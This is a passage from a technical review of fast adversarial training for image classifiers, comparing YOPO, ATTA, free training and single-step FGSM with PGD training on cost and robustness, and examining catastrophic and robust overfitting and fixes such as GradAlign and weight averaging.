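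A fixed p becomes less accurate as the alteration changes, and the number of full passes used to refresh it evidently mattered more than the number of attack steps. YOPO-5-3 and YOPO-3-5 both take 15 attack steps, but the first refreshes p five times and the second only three. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34, YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes to train and reached 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20, while YOPO-3-5 took 299 minutes and reached 43.04%. PGD-10 training took 2,713 minutes and reached 47.04%.

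YOPO-5-3 trained 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10 and reached slightly higher robust accuracy, but it ran for 40 epochs and PGD-10 ran for 105, which Zhang's group describes as common practice. Each epoch took 25.8 minutes with PGD-10 and 11.9 with YOPO-5-3, so YOPO was 2.2 times as fast per epoch. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from running fewer epochs. Zhang's group argues that YOPO needs fewer epochs because it learns from the intermediate alterations as well as the final one. That may be so, but a fair comparison would have run PGD for 40 epochs too.

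On MNIST, both methods used the same 55-epoch schedule. YOPO-5-10 matched the robustness of PGD-40 training in about 250 seconds, while PGD-40 took more than 1,250, so the fivefold speedup there came from the method itself.

Zhang's timings also show how much "free" depends on the baseline. Their standard CIFAR-10 run took 233 minutes, while free training with m = 8, using Shafahi's code, took 667 minutes, or 2.9 times as long. YOPO-5-3 took twice as long as standard training. The two methods were about equally robust. When Shafahi's group trained the same network with the same minibatch size and m = 10, free training scored 48.03%.

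The extra memory for YOPO should be small, because it has to keep p only for the current minibatch.

### ATTA: alterations carried across epochs

PGD training starts every attack from scratch, even though it attacked the same image one epoch earlier. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested whether the earlier alteration was still useful. They saved a network at the end of three successive epochs, made adversarial examples for each version, and tried them on the next epoch's version. The examples kept more than 93% of their effect, whether measured by errors caused or by loss. Examples made for separately trained networks transferred less well.

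The ATTA method stores the adversarial change made to each training image and builds on it in the next epoch. ATTA-k adds k new attack steps per epoch. In a test on CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a 12-step attack started from scratch. On MNIST, one step per epoch over 40 epochs matched a 35-step attack started from scratch.

Training programs usually shift and flip each image at random, so a stored alteration no longer lines up with the picture. Zheng and colleagues undo the shift and flip before storing the alteration, and they store it on a slightly enlarged image so that no part of it is cut off at the edge. Without this step, the robust accuracy of ATTA-1 dropped from 50.96% to 42.55%. The network also changes quickly early in training, which makes old alterations useless, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards them all every ten epochs and starts new ones.

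Zheng's group timed the competing methods on one 2080 Ti card, using the same kind of network as Zhang's group. The two groups reported similar accuracy for the older methods.

| Training | Time, Zhang (min) | Robust accuracy, Zhang | Time, Zheng (min) | Robust accuracy, Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 2,713 | 47.04% | 2,027 | 47.07% |
| Free, m = 8 | 667 | 47.00% | 640 | 47.68% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 476 | 47.98% | 335 | 48.24% |
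| ATTA-1 | – | – | 134 | 50.96% |
| ATTA-10 | – | – | 690 | 54.33% |

All robust accuracies in the table are under PGD-20. ATTA-1 had a clean accuracy of 85.71%, about two points below PGD-10.

ATTA-1 was 15 times as fast as PGD-10. ATTA-10 takes as many attack steps per update as PGD-10 but needed only a third of the time, mainly, it seems, because Zheng's group trained ATTA for 40 epochs and ran PGD on the longer schedule from the original PGD paper. Cutting the attack from ten steps to one then reduced the time by a further factor of 5.1. Stored alterations make this second speedup possible, but it lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points. Zheng's standard run took 55 minutes, so even ATTA-1 had a total multiplier of 2.4.

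Training a ResNet-50 with ATTA-2 on ImageNet at a radius of 2/255 took 97 hours on a single 2080 Ti. The model's robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 43.5%, about the same as free training's 43.4%, but its clean accuracy was 60.7%, almost four points lower than free training's.

The method's weakness is that it has to store an altered copy of the whole training set. For CIFAR-10 that takes about 1 GB, assuming images enlarged to 40 by 40 pixels and four bytes per value. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, which at the usual 224 by 224 pixels would take about 770 GB, or 190 GB at one byte per value. A GPU cannot hold that much, so the program has to move alterations to and from slower storage. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed related methods that also store the previous epoch's alterations, and acknowledged that this memory demand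 limits their use on ImageNet. Pan and Yao measured peak memory use of 18.6 GB for one of these methods on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.5 GB for PGD training.

### What stronger attacks found

By the end of 2019, networks trained with three different shortcuts had matched PGD-trained ones on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. This was good evidence that training doesn't need a strong attack built from scratch for each update. But the evaluations mostly used PGD with cross-entropy loss, which is also how the networks had been trained.

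Even within that family of attacks, ATTA-1's lead over PGD-10 training shrank from 3.9 points under PGD-20 to 1.4 under PGD-100. ATTA-1's accuracy fell from 50.96% to 48.18%, while PGD-10 training lost only 0.3 points. Zheng's group also tried an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and ATTA-1 kept 76% accuracy. That result is not much evidence of robustness, because the attack was weaker than PGD, which had already found adversarial examples for about half the images.

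AutoAttack was released in 2020, and Croce and Hein ran it on networks trained with free training and YOPO, but not ATTA. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 46.19% to 41.47% for free training, from 47.98% to 44.83% for YOPO, and from 47.04% to 44.04% for Mądry's PGD-trained network. YOPO still matched PGD training, while free training, which had appeared slightly ahead of PGD training in Shafahi's tests, was 2.6 points behind. The networks came from different groups with different recipes, which may account for some of that gap. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which used identical settings for both methods, free training tied with plain PGD at 44.3% under AutoAttack, though free training's clean accuracy was ten points lower.

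All three methods still built their attacks over several steps, but reduced the computation this required. Zheng's results seemed to confirm that accumulating steps was necessary, because training with one step per update, and nothing carried over, gave a robust accuracy of only 22.3%.

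## Single-step training with a random start, 2020

In 2020 Wong and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one attack step per update and no perturbations carried over between updates. This roughly matched Mądry's PGD-7 network and was twice what Zheng's group got from a single step. Wong's group made a small change to FGSM, starting the step at a random point in the allowed range instead of at the original image and making it slightly longer than the range's radius.

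Wong's group concluded that the method was as effective as PGD training and "no more costly than standard training in practice". Both claims depend on which training runs are compared. Under equal conditions, the method takes about twice as long as standard training, and PGD training with the same speed-ups is several points more robust.

### One step from a random point

Free training, which starts each minibatch with the alteration left over from the previous one, suggested the idea. Wong and colleagues guessed that the leftover helped only because it was not zero, in which case random noise should work as well. Their algorithm runs these four lines for every minibatch, where τ is the learning rate:

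δ ← a random value for each pixel, uniform between −ε and ε

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), with α = 1.25ε

δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)

θ ← θ − τ · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

On CIFAR-10 the radius is 8/255 and the step is 10/255. If the gradient is positive for a pixel, the step raises that pixel by 10/255. A pixel that the random start lowered by 5/255 moves to +5/255. One that the random start raised by 3/255 moves to +13/255, and clipping brings it back to +8/255. Any start above −2/255 ends at the edge of the range. This happens for 62.5% of pixels, and the rest end between +2/255 and +8/255.

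By the common count the per-update multiplier is 2, as for any single-step attack.

### Why the start and the step size matter

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs with several versions of the method to find out which details mattered, and averaged three runs of each. They tested with PGD-50 and ten random restarts, a stronger attack than the PGD-20 used in most 2019 papers. The third column below is calculated from the start and step size.

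| Start | Step | Pixels ending at the edge | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 100% | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous minibatch's alteration | 8/255 | varies | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 50% | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 62.5% | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 100% | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In the two versions that failed, the change to every pixel ended at the edge of the allowed range. Both networks suffered catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to PGD attacks during training. The step size had little margin for error, since 10/255 worked best and anything above 11/255 gave 0% accuracy against PGD.

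Wong's group attributed the failures to a lack of variety in the alterations. They argued that a network that only sees pixels moved by the full radius becomes robust to those alterations but stays vulnerable to smaller ones. When they attacked a failed network with PGD, the successful alterations did tend to lie inside the range instead of at its edge. But the second row of the table fits this explanation badly. If the first alteration is zero, as in free training, full-radius steps can only produce −ε, 0 or ε (except in pixels that are already nearly black or white), yet that version reached 42%.

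Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017, moving each pixel up or down by half the radius and then taking a step of the same size. Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks this way, and their robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the method worked in some runs and failed in others. A uniform start over the whole range raised the average to 72.9%. Adding a full-length step raised it to 86.2% and cut the standard deviation to less than one point. The longer step didn't help on its own, and accuracy averaged 26.5%.

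### Speed-ups borrowed from standard training

The headline result was training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, compared with more than three days using Mądry's code. Most of the speedup came from techniques unrelated to the attack, which competitors had developed for Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, a contest to train an ordinary classifier to a set accuracy in the least time or for the least money. The targets were 94% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

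Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, describes how one winning team did it. When the team entered, the leading CIFAR-10 entry took a little over an hour. The team got a ResNet-18 to 94% in ten minutes, and a student working separately got a modified network there in six minutes on one GPU. Three of their techniques reappear in the work of Wong's group:

- A cyclic learning rate rises slowly to a very high value and then falls again. The large updates in the middle let a network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds.
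- Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which newer GPUs process faster.
- Progressive resizing trains on small images first and on larger ones later. Wong's group used it only for ImageNet.

Wong and colleagues used the first two of these with three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and looked for the fewest epochs that gave 45% robust accuracy. For comparison, they timed the original PGD and free training code on the same model of card, a 2080 Ti.

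| Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 1,456.22 | 205 | 4,966 |
| Free, m = 8, original code | 197.77 | 205 | 674 |
| PGD-7 with speed-ups | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8, with speed-ups | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
| FGSM, random start, with speed-ups | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |

The times per epoch in the last three rows are close to the 8:1:2 ratio that the common count predicts. Multiplying the numbers in this ratio by the number of epochs gives 80 passes per training image for PGD-7, 80 for free training and 30 for FGSM. Free training no longer had an advantage over PGD-7. It benefited less from the cyclic schedule, and its highest learning rate was 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the other two.

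Training time fell by a factor of 783 from the first row to the last. The general speed-ups cut PGD-7 training from 4,966 minutes to 17.49, a factor of 284. Replacing PGD-7 with the single-step attack, FGSM, cut the time further to 6.34 minutes, a factor of 2.8. An epoch of FGSM training is 4.1 times as fast as one of PGD-7, but FGSM needed 1.5 times as many epochs.

The factor of 284 combines a factor of about 20 from fewer epochs and 14 from faster ones. According to the notes published with the code (*Fast FGSM*), mixed precision and the cyclic learning rate can cut PGD training from about 3.5 days to just over an hour. But the original PGD code also trained a different, much wider network. When Wong's group timed the same training on ImageNet with and without mixed precision, mixed precision saved only 17% of the time for FGSM and 26% for free training. The smaller network therefore probably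 accounts for most of the factor of 14.

The short schedule and the single-step attack are not independent. Wong and colleagues warn that some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs make FGSM training more likely to collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed a fix so that the method could run for many epochs. A developer who needs a long run therefore could not count on the factor of 2.8 from the original recipe.

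### ImageNet in twelve hours

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 15 epochs, using a machine with four 2080 Ti cards. They reran free training on the same machine with the original code.

| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
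| FGSM, random start | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

FGSM training was 4.3 times as fast as free training and produced about equally robust classifiers, but their clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at the smaller radius and 5 points lower at the larger one. Part of the speedup came from mixed precision, which only the FGSM runs used. With mixed precision, free training took 38.76 hours, which reduces the factor to 3.2.

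Progressive resizing and the short schedule account for part of what remains. At 4/255, Wong's group gave free training all the same techniques and the same compute as FGSM. Free training reached 27.8% robust and 50.5% clean accuracy, 2.4 and 5 points lower than FGSM, though the group cautions that it didn't tune the settings for free training.

### Is it as cheap as standard training?

Wong and colleagues wrote that their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet times roughly matched those for quickly training a standard model. On CIFAR-10, this is true compared with the contest results of April 2018, when the best single-GPU run took about six minutes. But standard training had become much faster by the time their paper appeared. *ResNet9*, a blog post by Lambda, a company that sells GPU computing, reports that a standard network reached 94% accuracy in 131 seconds on a 2080 Ti. The robust classifier took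 2.9 times as long on the same model of card, though with a larger network.

Wong's robust training run on ImageNet took 49 hours of 2080 Ti time. In Lambda's *Reproduce Fast.ai/DIUx imagenet18 with a Titan RTX server*, a standard ResNet-50 reached the contest target in 2.36 hours on eight Titan RTX cards, or 19 card-hours. The Titan RTX was 1.3 times as fast as the 2080 Ti in Lambda's CIFAR-10 test. If that ratio holds for ImageNet, the standard run would take about 25 hours of 2080 Ti time, about half as long as Wong's run.

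Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) ran a cleaner test in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, changing only the attack. They trained a ResNet-50 for 150 epochs with no attack, with a one-step attack and with a seven-step attack. They limited the overall size of the alteration (its Euclidean length) instead of the change to each pixel, which makes little difference to the running time. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The last column is calculated from the published hours.

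| Dataset | GPUs | Standard (hours) | One step (hours) | Seven steps (hours) | One step ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 2 | 17.7 | 39.8 | 127.5 (estimate) | 2.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 8 | 8.4 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 1.5 |

The ratio is slightly above 2 on two cards. It is lower on eight cards, probably because of the fixed communication time that also seems to have lowered Gupta's ratios. Goodwin and colleagues write that single-step training on eight cards is about as fast as standard training, but they compare it with standard training on two cards.

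Standard training has kept getting faster. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) cut it to a few seconds, compared with about five minutes for an ordinary ResNet-18. The factor of about 2 from matched runs is still a better estimate of how much more training robustness requires than the ratio of six minutes to three seconds, because some of the newer techniques might speed up adversarial training as well.

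### Is it as robust as PGD training?

The claim of parity rests on comparing the new network's 46.06% with the 45.8% of Mądry's 2017 network, which had a different architecture and was tested against a weaker attack. Wong and colleagues also used PGD-7 to train a network with their own architecture and speed-ups. That network did considerably better, though it was trained for longer than it needed to reach the 45% target.

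| Training with speed-ups | Epochs | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 30 | 12.17 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 20.91 | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 68.8 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

PGD-7 took 5.7 times as long as FGSM and was 4.6 percentage points more robust. Comparing the time each method takes to reach 45% does not show this gap, because both can reach it. Training for 30 epochs instead of 15 improved FGSM by about one point, while training for 40 instead of 10 improved PGD-7 by almost six. If the target had been 50%, the table of training times would have had no entry for FGSM, because FGSM did not reach it.

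The ImageNet experiments did not include a PGD run for comparison. The ResNet-50 that Shafahi's group had trained against PGD-2 at 4/255 was about 6 points more robust than the FGSM network and 9 points more accurate on clean images, but it took far more compute to train.

Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack and confirmed that its robustness was real. They measured a robust accuracy of 43.21%, less than a point below that of Mądry's PGD-trained network from 2017. But PGD training had improved since then, and a PGD-trained network that Leslie Rice, one of Wong's co-authors, published with colleagues in 2020 scored 53.42%.

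For MNIST, Wong's group produced stronger evidence than any attack can give. They trained two small networks at a radius of 0.3, one with FGSM and one with PGD-40. They then used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to determine whether any permitted alteration to each test image could change the network's answer. At a radius of 0.1, the FGSM network was provably correct on 96.8% of images and the PGD network on 96.7%.

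The proof covers only a radius of 0.1, a third of the radius used in training, because the calculation at 0.3 would have taken too long. At 0.3 the group used PGD attacks instead, and measured accuracies of 88.77% for FGSM training and 89.90% for PGD training. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack later lowered the FGSM figure to 82.93%, mostly through the gradient-free Square Attack, while Mądry's MNIST network kept 88.50%. The two kinds of training were therefore equal at the radius where exact verification was possible, but at 0.3 the PGD tests had overestimated the FGSM network's robustness. Part of the gap between the AutoAttack figures may be due to other differences between the two networks.

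Single-step training also works better at smaller radii in other settings. Goodwin and colleagues found that networks trained with one step were more accurate than those trained with seven against weak test attacks, but less accurate against strong ones. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared the two methods for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained network to a new dataset. FGSM without a random start came close to PGD-7 at 8/255 and closer at 4/255. On one dataset, a Swin transformer fine-tuned with FGSM instead of PGD-7 lost 0.11 points of robust accuracy and gained 1.54 points of clean accuracy.

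The 2026 benchmark of Pan and Yao gives the best-controlled comparison for training from scratch at 8/255. Over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start took 1,902 seconds and averaged 43.1% under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao describe weight averaging, which smooths a network's weights over the course of training, as part of the standard settings for every method, so the fair comparison is probably with PGD training that also uses it. That scored 50.5% in 7,027 seconds, about seven points higher than FGSM. Plain PGD training averaged 44.3% and took 6,954 seconds, 3.7 times as long as FGSM.

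The average also does not show how unreliable the single-step method was. Across three runs that differed only in random seed, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with less than 0.2 for either version of PGD training.

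## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

The wide spread between single-step runs probably comes from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness during training. Wong's group named the problem in 2020 and avoided it on CIFAR-10 with a random start and a tuned step size. Later that year, two researchers at EPFL showed that these precautions fail at a slightly larger perturbation radius. How much compute a single-step attack can save therefore depends on whether developers can prevent the collapse.

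### A collapse that looks like progress

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM without a random start, at a radius of 8/255. At first, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, with average loss under PGD at most 5% higher than under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

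A developer who tested only with the training attack would see robust accuracy double. Clean accuracy would not reveal the failure either. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of training and saved the weights every 100 batches. From one checkpoint to the next, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Clean accuracy probably rose because the network is in effect training on clean images once FGSM stops finding harmful alterations. Even testing with a weak multi-step attack can mislead. In Pan's runs, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

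A somewhat stronger test detects the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped sharply. By the usual count, this adds less than 1% to an epoch's compute. With this early stopping, plain FGSM kept some robustness, reaching 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 71.14%, 14 points lower than when training ran to the end.

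### Why one step can miss the worst case

FGSM is certain to find the worst permitted alteration only if the loss is locally linear, meaning that its gradient is the same everywhere within the radius. Otherwise the step can overshoot. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is 1.0 at the original image, rises to 3.0 when the pixels have moved by 4/255, and falls to 0.5 at 8/255. A single FGSM step of 8/255 ends at a loss of 0.5, while PGD with steps of 2/255 stays near the peak.

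Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only at the points FGSM reaches. Weights that make the network robust and weights that bend the loss as in the example both achieve this, so the training objective does not favor either.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

gradient alignment = E [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is random noise, uniform between −ε and ε for each pixel, and E is the average over images and noise. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the ResNet-18, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, as robustness collapsed. From then on, the gradient at the original image was almost useless for predicting the gradient elsewhere within the radius.

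Both fell together, so whether one caused the other cannot be determined from these measurements alone. The collapse was easier to examine in a much smaller network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, each a small grid of weights that slides across the image. Under FGSM training at 10/255, this network collapsed around epoch 6, in the same way as the ResNet. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector known to amplify fine-grained noise, and its weights kept growing.

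This filter's outputs on an unaltered image were mostly negative, and the network's next operation replaces negative values with zero. A little random noise pushed nearly half the outputs above zero, which completely changed the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this one filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The failure therefore does not require a deep network or many parameters, but the researchers could not identify particular filters responsible for it in deep networks.

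Gradient alignment also helps explain why FGSM training works at first. Before training, when its weights were random, the ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85. For a single-layer network with random weights, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 when the numbers of filters and image patches are very large. The loss is therefore nearly linear within the radius when training starts, and becomes strongly curved only later as the weights change.

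### What the random start does

Wong and his co-authors credited the random start with making the alterations more varied, since it produces pixels changed by less than the full radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that it helps by making the alterations shorter. The start often moves a pixel in the opposite direction to the gradient step, so the step ends short of the edge. For an image with d pixel values and a step size α, the average Euclidean length of the alteration is at most

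√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

For images of realistic size, this bound is nearly exact. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the three terms under the second root are −0.326ε², 0.781ε² and 0.333ε², which sum to 0.789ε² and give a root of 0.888ε. At a radius of 8/255, the alteration is therefore as long as one that moves every pixel by about 7/255, while plain FGSM moves every pixel by 8/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so the random start reduces this error by about a fifth.

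To test whether variety in the pixel changes matters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD-10 but adjusted each attack so that every pixel changed by the full radius. The network still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10. They then tested the effect of perturbation length by running FGSM without a random start, using a step of 7/255. With early stopping, this reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% for FGSM with a random start and well above the 36.35% for FGSM with a full step.

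The length formula also fits Wong's own runs at 8/255. The two versions that collapsed moved every pixel to the edge of the range, which makes the alteration as long as possible. The version with a random start and a step of 8/255 stayed robust, and its alterations were equivalent in length to moving every pixel by 6.5/255.

The version that started from the previous minibatch's alteration did too. That version fits the variety account badly. If the old alteration is unrelated to the new gradient, about a third of the pixels end up unchanged and the rest change by the maximum allowed, so the alteration's length is again equivalent to 6.5/255.

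The random start also seems to help in some way besides shortening the alterations. Without early stopping, plain FGSM works only up to a radius of 6/255. The random start works up to 9/255, where its alterations are as long as if every pixel had moved by 8/255. Training therefore worked with longer alterations when it used a random start. *SORA* (2026), in its review of earlier remedies, describes a 2022 method that uses larger noise and removes the clipping. That method supports the same conclusion, because both changes make the alterations longer.

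On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these runs with other random seeds because of the compute required.

### Larger radii and GradAlign

On CIFAR-10, single-step training with a random start works at a radius of 9/255, just above the usual 8/255, but gives 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Early stopping recovers part of the loss, giving 22.24% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10.

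The limit also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, training with a random start ended at 0% robust accuracy even at 8/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. A single-step method that works on one dataset may therefore fail at the same radius on another.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed preventing the collapse directly by adding a penalty, which they call GradAlign, to the FGSM training loss:

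L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The penalty is zero when the gradients at the original image and at a random nearby point agree. The weight λ sets how strongly training favours this. Each update takes considerably longer because the program must differentiate an expression that already contains gradients.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, averaged over five runs. The test attack was PGD-50 with ten restarts, on 1,000 test images.

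| Training | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, GradAlign closes half of the gap in robust accuracy between the random start and PGD-10. At 16/255, it comes within 4.4 points of PGD-10. The fairest single-step baseline at 16/255 is the early-stopped random start, which reaches 22.24%, and GradAlign closes about 60% of the gap between that baseline and PGD-10. GradAlign's clean accuracy of 58.46% is also close to PGD-10's 60.28%.

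GradAlign's advantage was smaller under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.54%, compared with 42.80% for the random start, and fell to 20.56% at 16/255. On SVHN at 8/255, it scored 42.08%, still ten points below PGD-10's 52.08%.

Free training and PGD-2 also failed at a radius of 16/255, so using more than one attack step does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. The five PGD-2 runs had a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that some collapsed and others did not. The number of steps needed for reliable training evidently grows with the radius, so shorter attacks save less compute at larger radii.

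GradAlign is the best evidence that misaligned gradients help cause the collapse, because raising alignment prevented it. Penalizing the gradient's size, which doesn't directly control its direction, was much less reliable at 16/255, averaging 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11 points.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran GradAlign three times at 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, and all three runs ended at 0% accuracy under PGD. Their λ might have been too low, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw collapses at low values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a wide range of values worked, but the later result shows that GradAlign isn't reliable in every training set-up.

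### Robust overfitting

Training with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs slightly lowered robust accuracy on test images, although no collapse occurred in runs of up to 200 epochs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, had described this gradual loss as robust overfitting, which also affects multi-step training. The network keeps becoming more robust on its training images while becoming less robust on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, robustness to PGD disappears on both.

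The losses can be large. The table shows the best robust accuracy during PGD training and the average over the last five epochs, calculated from the published error rates.

| Dataset | Radius | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best CIFAR-10 network appeared shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate was first cut. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the later decline, and their best results were worse. No regularisation or data-augmentation method on its own significantly improved on early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Training with additional unlabelled images could do better at some epochs, but the results varied widely between epochs.

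Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone made plain PGD training about as robust as newer methods. It reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had also used an early checkpoint. Both groups chose their checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates both figures.

Unlike most ways of improving robustness, early stopping can also reduce compute, because the epochs after the best one are unnecessary. The shortcuts of 2019 and 2020 matched a PGD network that Mądry's group had trained for about 205 epochs. Stopping that network earlier would probably have raised its robust accuracy by several points, making it a harder baseline to match.

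Weight averaging makes the choice of stopping point less delicate. The program keeps a second set of weights θ′ and updates it after each training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

When τ is just below 1, θ′ is a smoothed version of the recent weights, and computing it needs no extra gradients. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that testing θ′ instead of θ raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs.

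Averaging delays robust overfitting but does not remove it. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), the averaged network also became less robust late in training. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) partly explains the benefit in theory. In its analysis, averaging halves an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance, though the actual gap may not shrink as much.

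### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Pan found that weight averaging also protects against catastrophic overfitting, at least for a while. When the ordinary weights of the FGSM-trained network collapsed, the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. An earlier benchmark included 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the ordinary weights collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of those runs and did not collapse in the other seven.

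To study what had changed, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and measured the network along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't bring them back.

The loss may look flatter than it would in other set-ups. Pan's protocol uses strong label smoothing, which trains the network towards roughly 60% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%. With ten classes, the loss then cannot fall below about 1.5, while giving every class equal probability yields 2.3, so even a large rise in accuracy under FGSM changes the loss by a fairly small percentage.

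Pan's theory also assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, because otherwise averaging would not cancel it. He acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method he used for these measurements, and that resetting the weights to their average does not prevent catastrophic overfitting there.

His finer measurements show that the collapse is less sudden than it appears from one epoch to the next. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Images the network had classified by a small margin tended to lose robustness first.

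Zhao's group compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They suggest the network learns to recognise a pattern in the FGSM alteration that indicates the correct class, much as in the label leaking that Kurakin's group described. Two interventions support this explanation. When they penalised similar FGSM patterns across images of the same class, training at 16/255 no longer collapsed. The collapsed networks also had a few unusually large or small weights, and penalising such outliers kept training stable in all three runs, with a final accuracy of 22.70% under PGD-50.

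Other evidence from Zhao's group fits this explanation less well. A pattern that reveals the class should differ between classes, but after the collapse the alterations for different classes overlapped almost completely. The group explains the overlap by describing the pattern as a weak trigger that makes up only a small part of the alteration.

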